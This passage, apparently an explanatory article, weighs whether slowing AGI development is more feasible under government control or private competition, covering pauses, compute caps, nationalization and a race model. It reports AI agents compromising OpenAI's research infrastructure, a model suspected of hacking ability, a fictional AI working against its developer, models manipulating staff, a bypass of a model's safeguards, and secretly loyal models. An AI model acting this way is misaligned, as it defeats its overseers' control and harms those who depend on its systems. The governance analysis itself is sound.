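# Slowing AGI development under state control or private competition

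## What a slowdown would involve and who could order it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build it. Some of the people building it want to go more slowly because they do not think anyone knows how to keep such systems under control. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AGI development. It could happen while private firms compete under outside rules, as they mostly do now, or after a government has taken charge of the work. People who favor a slowdown disagree about which of these would make it easier to achieve.

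### Kinds of slowdown

The most extreme form of slowdown is a pause, a temporary halt to training AI systems beyond a stated level. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no major lab did so.

A smaller pause happened in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI discovered that its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the firm shut down its training service and then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. Other research continued, though the experiments on Astra, its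 most advanced class of models, mostly tested the new safety and security measures.

A developer can also keep training but more slowly than it could, for example by spacing out its larger training runs or testing for longer between them. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for a voluntary slowdown of this kind across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

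A release pause is much weaker, because the developer withholds a model from the public while development continues inside the firm or the state. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that the firm gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. By early June, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Withholding Mythos limited who could use it but did not keep Anthropic from bringing out newer models, and by mid-June there was a Mythos 5 and a public-access version of it called Fable 5.

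Development may keep accelerating even if a developer withholds a model, since its own researchers can still use it. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied this at Anthropic using internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the results: capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the gain. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, so anyone who looked only at public models could have missed it. METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the gain, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted. Whatever the cause, a release pause would do nothing about the acceleration and would make it harder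 for outsiders to notice.

An international agreement would extend some restriction across borders. The most ambitious version comes from Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely. They think that could take decades. They want governments to first build an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop on demand. A government could support building the Off Switch without supporting a Halt. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* leaves open the possibility of a slowdown. Among the global decisions that safety research could inform, it includes whether the whole field should slow down as it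 nears recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

### Compute, and why chips are the usual point of control

Most proposals for enforcing a slowdown rely on controlling computing power. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its performance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the main first stage of training a language model, a common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, finishing in 100 days would take about 26,000 chips.

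A set of 26,000 chips is hard to hide because it fills large buildings and draws a great deal of power, and few companies can make the chips. Algorithms and finished models are harder to track, since researchers take their ideas from job to job and a model is a file that someone can copy. A government that knows where the chips are therefore has a fair idea of who can train which models. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably quite visible to rival states for now, because advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

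A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the number of chips an actor may run together. The closest the United States has come is a reporting rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large chip clusters with the government. The reporting threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, whereas a cap would prohibit anything above a threshold like that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

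The effect of a legal slowdown would depend heavily on what the law counts, as OpenAI's experience this summer illustrates. On 7 August the firm found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, and it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed, and the other models must already have been using about three times as many chips. OpenAI's interpretation is that researchers who could not use the chips on Astra found other uses for them. The evidence covers only one week, one firm and one type of training, but it suggests that a limit on a particular model will mostly move work to other models. A limit on all the chips a developer runs would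 be harder to get around, but also a much greater sacrifice for the developer.

### From competing firms to a government project

Who could order a slowdown depends on who runs the development. Under arm's-length regulation, which is one end of the range of possibilities, private firms decide what to build and a government enforces rules without running the firms. Each firm's management can slow its own work, but slowing every firm takes a law or an agreement among them.

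The other end of the range is a single government-run project. Barnett and Scher describe an American version in which the government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. On paper, an official could stop such a project with one order. But the project they describe is meant to win, and they list an arms race among its drawbacks. For the purposes of a slowdown, a government has control if it directs the leading developer's main decisions on training and use, even if it does not own the developer.

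Soft nationalization lies between the two. The government gains increasing command over private labs through contracts, orders and security rules, without owning them. The Cairo Review describes how this might proceed in the United States. Officials would first monitor the labs through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large clusters. They would then gain a say over particular decisions, with access to training runs and conditions on some releases. Later steps would include classified development work, secure facilities and government priority on chips and power. Seizure would become a serious option only if all this failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

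Barnett and Scher also consider a world outside the range, in which states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. No one within a country has to order a slowdown, but the risk of war is high.

The United States is in the early stages of soft nationalization. Its leading labs are still privately owned at the end of 2026. Early in the year the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which would not let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In June an executive order created a voluntary channel for labs to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order did not require a licence, but executives reportedly came to see early access as expected. The same month the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 through an export-control order, after Amazon's cloud business reportedly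 alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review found it unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model in such a case. Cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised.

Almost all of this concerned who may use finished models, for what, and when. A slowdown requires limits on training, which the US government had done much less to impose.

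China is further along toward state control in practice, though it has not nationalized its labs either. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach state steering. Beijing can use Party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power to influence private labs, so it has little need to seize them. A nationalized lab might also fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power, because the labs depend on the freedom to experiment and on engineers who could leave. American labs are closer to the state in military and intelligence work. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, while there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work. Many Chinese analysts already treat the American labs as part of a national-security project.

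### Why timing matters

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, horizons will grow about tenfold in a year. If two developers started level and one paused for six months, the other would end up with a horizon about three times as long.

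OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers' work. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

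Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the first kind of number has misled forecasters. He compared estimates derived from METR's trend with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle, and 41 times as long as those Google's could. He also finds that real-world ability is growing more slowly than the forecasts imply. METR concedes part of this, since its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and agents do worse on messy ones. So the 27 hours should not be read as a day's work by an experienced employee. But OpenAI's success rates on the shorter tasks, the sort of evidence Naam prefers, still doubled in seven months. Arms treaties often take years to negotiate, and even if progress is as slow as Naam finds, an arrangement that takes that long may arrive after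 the systems it was meant to hold back.

### Five questions about feasibility

Whether a slowdown is feasible depends on five questions, which need separate answers because an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Will someone decide to slow? Whoever has the power to do it must prefer slowing to carrying on. OpenAI did in July 2026, after its own agents had compromised its systems. It is less clear who would do it before anything had gone wrong.

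2. Can they bind every developer at home? OpenAI's pause put no limit on Anthropic or Google. A government can reach further if it has the legal power, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

3. Will rivals abroad follow? Much depends on the lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A country nine months ahead can pause for six and still be in front. With a lead of two months it has to trust the other side, or accept falling behind.

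4. Can cheating be seen? Verification is the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Its main object is breakout, a secret or open return to forbidden development. Counting chips helps only if inspectors can also tell what the chips are doing.

5. Will the restraint last? Idle chips are expensive, and the people who own them will look for something else to do with them. At OpenAI that took about a week.

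## The case that state control makes a slowdown easier

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. The case for state control starts from this problem. If a government runs the only project in the country allowed to build AGI, its leaders can slow the work without falling behind a domestic competitor.

The full argument has five premises: state control replaces many decision-makers with one; it ends the race between domestic firms; it gives the project a budget that does not depend on selling the next model; it puts chips, staff and secrets under one command, so that nobody can continue the work elsewhere; and only states can sign the treaties that a worldwide slowdown would need. Few people hold all five, and some who hold most of them want a government project mainly to speed up development.

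### One decision-maker

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for how a government project could stop itself. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. In her view, one key advantage of centralizing is that the government could set a single list of pause thresholds (capabilities at which development must halt) without worrying that the least careful firm would gain by ignoring them. Companies have published their own thresholds, but many are vague, and competition weakens them. When she wrote, Anthropic's policy allowed the firm to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

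In her design, any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. The request goes to one duty officer, who carries it out and avoids contact with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. Longer halts need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts decides whether training resumes if nobody below them settles the matter. The President can also order an immediate halt.

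Even when nobody has raised an alarm, the project needs the board's approval before it starts a large training run or uses a new model internally. Its staff must present evidence that the step is safe, and a supermajority of the board must agree, so the project waits if the board is divided. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to produce such evidence for very advanced models by the time developers can train them, and she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

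Competing firms seem unlikely to volunteer for a board like this, but a government could impose one on them. The closest precedent she cites is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial nuclear power plants and sets binding safety rules for them but doesn't run them. Congress could in principle give a similar body power over private training runs. A government project would make the board's job easier, because the board would have only one frontier effort to oversee, and its members would have the same access to data centers and staff as people working on site.

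### Revenue from the next model

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders explain why a private developer has to keep selling. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so a developer has little time to earn back what it spent. A firm that skipped a generation would have less to sell while still having to cover the costs of the last one.

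If the two companies fail in the financial markets, Schneier and Sanders want the United States to take them over and run their research like the national laboratories and their data centers like public utilities. The government could then end the competing training runs and decide how much training to do by weighing its cost against its benefit to the public.

They worry mostly about waste and private power. They consider AGI a fanciful goal, so they would have the public labs stop pursuing it and make AI more useful instead. Their condition that investors first abandon the companies also weakens the proposal as a way to slow development. If that happened, frontier training would probably slow without government action, and a public takeover could sustain work that the market had stopped funding.

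In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying for them and without waiting for a crash. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, since a handful of owners control a technology that could kill large numbers of people. He is appalled that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and continues to develop it.

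Whether the state pays for the companies could affect the pace of development afterwards. If a government bought them at anything near the trillion-dollar valuations people were discussing in June, it would have a very large sum to recover, most obviously by selling access to new models. If it confiscated them, it would not have to recover that money, but it would presumably face a long fight in the courts.

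### A model of the race

Much of the case rests on the claim that competition makes developers careless and that fewer competitors would make them less so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has these parts:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value in that range equally likely.
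- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

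The value of µ determines how much skill matters. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 5, skill usually decides the race, but if µ is 0.5, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The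 probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance is 80%. Each team wins less often when there are more teams, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness and has less reason to be cautious.

The simplest argument for a single project is that a team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. It chooses full safety (s = 1), and the risk falls to zero.

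The results change if the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its safety to just under s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), its expected payoff if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

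Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two settings, one where recklessness matters a great deal and one where skill dominates and the teams are less hostile:

| Setting | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
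| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams mean more risk when every team's capability is public. The same is true when no team knows any capability, even its own, unless skill matters so much that all the teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than recklessness. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a five-team race. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ, the importance of skill relative to recklessness, passes about 3.8.

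Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, and that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. AI developers today can learn a lot about one another from public benchmarks, but much less about their rivals' unreleased models. Their knowledge is probably somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and in that range merging usually helps but is not certain to.

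### Where the model fits badly

The research groups inside a real project compete for chips, promotion and credit, and each can gain by being less careful than the others, so merging five companies might leave something closer to five teams than to one. When OpenAI restricted its most advanced models this summer, its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week, even though they all had the same employer. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organizational incentives inside a government project to favor people with less cautious views of the risk, so she wants junior staff to be able to stop a run.

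Regulation could also change the result without a merger. Suppose a regulator could make every team keep s at 0.9 or above. Teams at the minimum would all give up the same 0.9 points, so complying would not change their ranking and the most capable would still win. The risk of disaster would be at most 10%, whether there were two teams or fifty. But s is just a number in the model, and a real regulator has to judge from the outside how safe a training run is. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organization Forethought leaves open how effectively regulation could reduce racing between Western projects. The advantage of state control over regulation is therefore smaller than a comparison between one team and five suggests. It depends on how much better an owner can see and enforce safety than a regulator can.

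Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the argument. In the model they are additional teams, so if five American firms merge while one Chinese project carries on, the number of teams falls from six to two. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Rival companies may mind losing to each other much less than the American and Chinese governments would. With µ = 1, six teams with an enmity of 0.3 have a 44% chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance, so the merger would slightly increase the risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but in the model, going from six teams to two reduces the risk unless enmity at least triples.

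The model also gives every team the same odds of being capable, although a merged project would have far more chips and researchers than any of the projects that formed it. A large advantage over the runner-up would let the merged project be safer, at least when both sides can see the gap.

### A lead to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this advantage central to his case for a government project. He published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, which would not look like ordinary nationalization, and he thinks their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's.

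Aschenbrenner thinks the country may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. In the model with public capabilities, a leader can do this because its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. A single project could decide by itself to use its lead over China this way, whereas competing labs would have to coordinate before any of them could use the lead they jointly hold.

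Aschenbrenner also doubts that private labs would have a lead at all, because he expects China to steal their models. Anyone who copies a model's parameters catches up with it at once. To prevent this, he wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, less freedom for them to leave, secure workplaces, and physical protection for data centers. He thinks much of this is beyond a private company. These measures would also help with a slowdown, because they would make it harder for researchers to take their ideas to someone who had not agreed to slow down.

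If a government controlled the chips, it would block most of the remaining ways to develop AGI outside its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

Aschenbrenner expects events to move too fast for regulation. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Safety tests on the latest system are ambiguous, and officials have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead with it. A regulator that takes years to agree on standards would be little help. But officials would be under enormous pressure to go ahead with the training run, and Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident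 that a government project would handle such decisions competently.

### Control for speed and control for restraint

The project Aschenbrenner describes would be extremely fast. He wants Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and the Western effort to use every chip it can find. Its leaders would try to build AGI quickly while keeping the option to slow down. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called with fewer qualifications for a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to racing to AGI.

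Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that a government project would exist to reach AGI before America's adversaries, but she wants its leaders to be able to abandon that goal if they find they cannot reach it safely. From the beginning, such a project would need the thresholds and board she proposes. She warns that without enough caution and security, it could damage national security more than leaving development where it is now.

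Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, accept part of the case. The advantages they list for a US government project include a centralized ability to implement safeguards and less spread of dangerous capabilities. But in the project they describe, the government uses its control to race. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both this project and light regulation of private firms, and the risk of war as higher under the project.

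*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same powers could serve both purposes. It is a forecast written as a story, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an AI system, Agent-4, that does most of its research and may be working against the company. A Chinese project is two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4, the government gets seats on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

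OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and trains a system that its staff can understand better. The replacement multiplies the pace of AI research by only 20, down from 70 with Agent-4, and the Chinese project begins to close the gap.

In November 2027, to protect the remaining lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American firms trailing OpenBrain and have them sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The firms agree in return for concessions, including a part in the project. The Chinese project still catches up in December, but OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power. By February 2028, four months after the vote, OpenBrain has regained the lead with a system that speeds up research 200-fold. In April, some people ask for more time, but development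 continues because the Chinese project is too close behind.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government needs some seats on a committee, a frightened public and evidence that something is wrong to get a slowdown, but it does not need to own anything. It takes command of the country's chips only afterwards, to protect the lead over China. *AI 2027* favors the vote to slow down over continuing to race, but does not recommend the rest of the ending. As fiction, it is evidence only of what a group of well-informed people found plausible, which evidently includes a government with a merged project and a close rival using the project to race.

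### Who can sign a treaty

A company cannot commit its country to a slowdown, so an international one needs governments. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to pool their work on superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government develop ways to check treaty compliance, and also set up a division to follow rivals' progress and prepare for negotiations.

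None of this requires the government to take over the firms. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have since proposed a treaty that leaves the firms in private hands. Unlike *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan involves many companies in several countries building up slowly and openly. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that private companies would work out step by step how to make AI safe, while regulators set limits.

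A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted this. The reader argued that a government would make a deal with China only if it thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to need one, and that such a government would hardly leave superintelligence to private companies. That may be right about what governments would want, in which case a government takeover would probably accompany a treaty. But the treaty could still work without a takeover. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opens privately owned chemical plants to international inspectors.

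## The case that a government is better at stopping others than itself

Opponents of state control think a government is much more likely to stop somebody else's project than its own. The case for state control assumes that people with the power to stop a project will use it when they should. But officials who ran an AGI project would have a stake in keeping it going, unlike the inspectors who visit private chemical plants.

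### Player and referee

When a regulator halts a private training run, the company bears most of the cost, and officials can take credit for being careful. In a government project, officials would be halting work they had funded, defended in public and called essential to national security. As both competitor and regulator, they could exempt the project from rules that apply to everyone else and keep its problems secret. If they had already closed or absorbed the other labs, few qualified people outside the project would be left to object.

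American leaders have already committed to developing AI quickly. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Lawfare reported. (Alignment is how well an AI system's goals match what people want from it.) Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI. His order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to the Hamiltonian Journal. These statements were not about a government AGI project, but a president who had one would find it harder to back away from them, because a halt would look like conceding the race.

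European governments exempted themselves when they negotiated the EU AI Act. The Act's *Recital 24* excludes AI used for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. Several member states, led by France, had campaigned for the exemptions, according to an investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*. Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, warns in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that this leaves military AI "largely outside regulation" while the line between military and civilian systems blurs. Private defence contractors benefit from the exemption too, but almost any government would classify its own AGI project as national security, which would exempt the whole project.

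Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, whereas the benefits of a military advantage come soon and at home. He therefore expects governments to restrict civilian AI while racing to arm themselves, as they did with nuclear technology. He thinks government control would probably slow AI progress overall but would advance the most dangerous uses relative to the rest.

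One reader of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* objected that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions, so a government's desire for weapons is no reason to leave companies unregulated. The reader added that companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, so slowing them would also slow the military, whether or not officials intended it. That seems right while the armed forces depend on private labs. Once a government has its own frontier project, it can restrict companies without slowing its own work. So although the objection defends regulation, it also gives people who want a slowdown a reason to keep development private.

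Secrecy would make it harder for anyone else to demand a halt. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Truman did not know until Roosevelt had died. Private labs also hide a great deal, including their strongest models, but an employee who exposes a company's secrets mainly risks being fired or sued, while one who exposes classified work risks prison.

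### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in the Forethought paper on whether there should be just one Western AGI project, which they published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They call it a rough research note. These are the effects they expect from merging Western development into one project, and the questions they could not settle:

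| | Effect of having one project | What they are unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western projects | Less, because no competing projects remain | Whether firms compete to be safer more than they compete to cut corners, and how far regulation can reduce racing |
| Racing with China | Unclear: the United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up | Whether pooling chips speeds the United States up more than other effects slow it, and how strongly China responds |
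| Concentration of power | More: less access to advanced AI for everyone else, and closer ties between the project and the US government | How well market mechanisms and checks and balances would work inside one project, and how concentrated power would become anyway |
| Security against theft | Unclear: fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but perhaps earlier and more serious attacks | How large the project would be, and how secure several projects could become |

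Their discussion of China is the part most relevant to a slowdown. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, so speeding up early to gain a lead could reduce racing later. Pooling the West's chips might produce such a lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could erase it. China might also centralize, try harder to steal the models, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

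Even if the lead grew, the government might not use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if part of the reason for centralizing is to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time may become politically harder. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's hope of using some of the lead for safety. To get the money and the chips, the leaders of a government project would have to persuade Congress and the public that losing to China was intolerable, and then persuade them to let China catch up by several months. Hadshar and Davidson present their warning as a possibility and do not test it against past programs.

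They are fairly optimistic about firms and think it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western projects. Competition can also push firms toward safety, because each has a reason to look for faults in the others' systems and to publish safety research that makes it look responsible. If customers want safer systems and can recognize them, firms have a reason to build them. A single project would have fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. The authors worry in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group without anyone else knowing.

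Their best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because they fear a coup or a permanent dictatorship. How easily each arrangement could slow down is only one of the factors they weigh. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field, and say that a higher figure could change their conclusion. They might also be wrong about regulation, since good rules are hard to write for such a new field. They think no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They expect the difference between a well-run and a badly run version of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

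Two of their claims bear on whether a slowdown is feasible, regardless of their verdict. They argue that regulation can restrain competing firms and that a national project promoted as a race would be hard to pause. There was little evidence for either claim when they wrote.

### A ban that includes governments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the six-month pause proposed in March 2023 was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) excerpts at length his *TIME* article calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms become more efficient. He wrote that they should be willing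 to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Yudkowsky's proposal would give states enormous power to stop others from developing AGI while forbidding states to develop it themselves. His reason is diplomatic. If the United States moves first, China has to see the move as an attempt to prevent a disaster, not to gain an advantage. An American ban that exempted the Pentagon would look to Beijing like an attempt to get ahead.

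No higher authority can enforce the rule against the American and Chinese governments, so each one's compliance would depend on the other's threats or its own restraint. Private development makes the rule somewhat easier for a government to accept. A government without an AGI project gives up some tax revenue and the option of starting a project when it signs, and companies bear most of the other losses. A government with a project has to close a program that its security agencies are probably already using, and many of the officials it consults will work for those agencies.

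### Opponents of state control who also oppose a slowdown

Some of the strongest critics of state control want AI to advance quickly. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects outright government ownership and softer arrangements such as equity stakes. He thinks officials would pick winners, and reviews and licences would stifle the experiments that made American technology companies successful. He also calls global bans on development "extreme".

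A project slowed by paperwork is different from one that its leaders can slow on purpose. This weakens the case for government ownership as a way to slow AI development, even if Thierer is right that it would cause stagnation. Bureaucracy might delay safety work as much as training, and officials under pressure to catch up could start by waiving the paperwork.

On his blog Marginal Revolution (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any administration. But he thinks a government that feels it has no control "will lunge and take over the whole thing", so he favors permanent, modest government interference that is somewhat useful for safety and gives officials a feeling of control. In *The AI arms race* (2026), on the same blog, he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes the bad guy itself.

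Cowen opposes a slowdown by anyone. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he warned that the government may be tempted to slow AI development but the country's enemies won't. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) predicted that even a voluntary pause would attract politicians, who might extend it indefinitely.

Cowen's description of how Washington influenced the labs before 2026 is more useful for judging feasibility than his preferences are. The companies kept national-security officials informed of their progress. Everyone understood that if the officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and stricter rules would probably follow. That gave the companies a reason to keep their products relatively safe. The arrangement depended on a threat from people who did not run the labs. Cowen thought it had worked relatively well but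 could not last, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 had already weakened it. As he describes it, the system affected which products companies showed and released, but he gives no example of it slowing a training run.

### Why a regulator may not be neutral either

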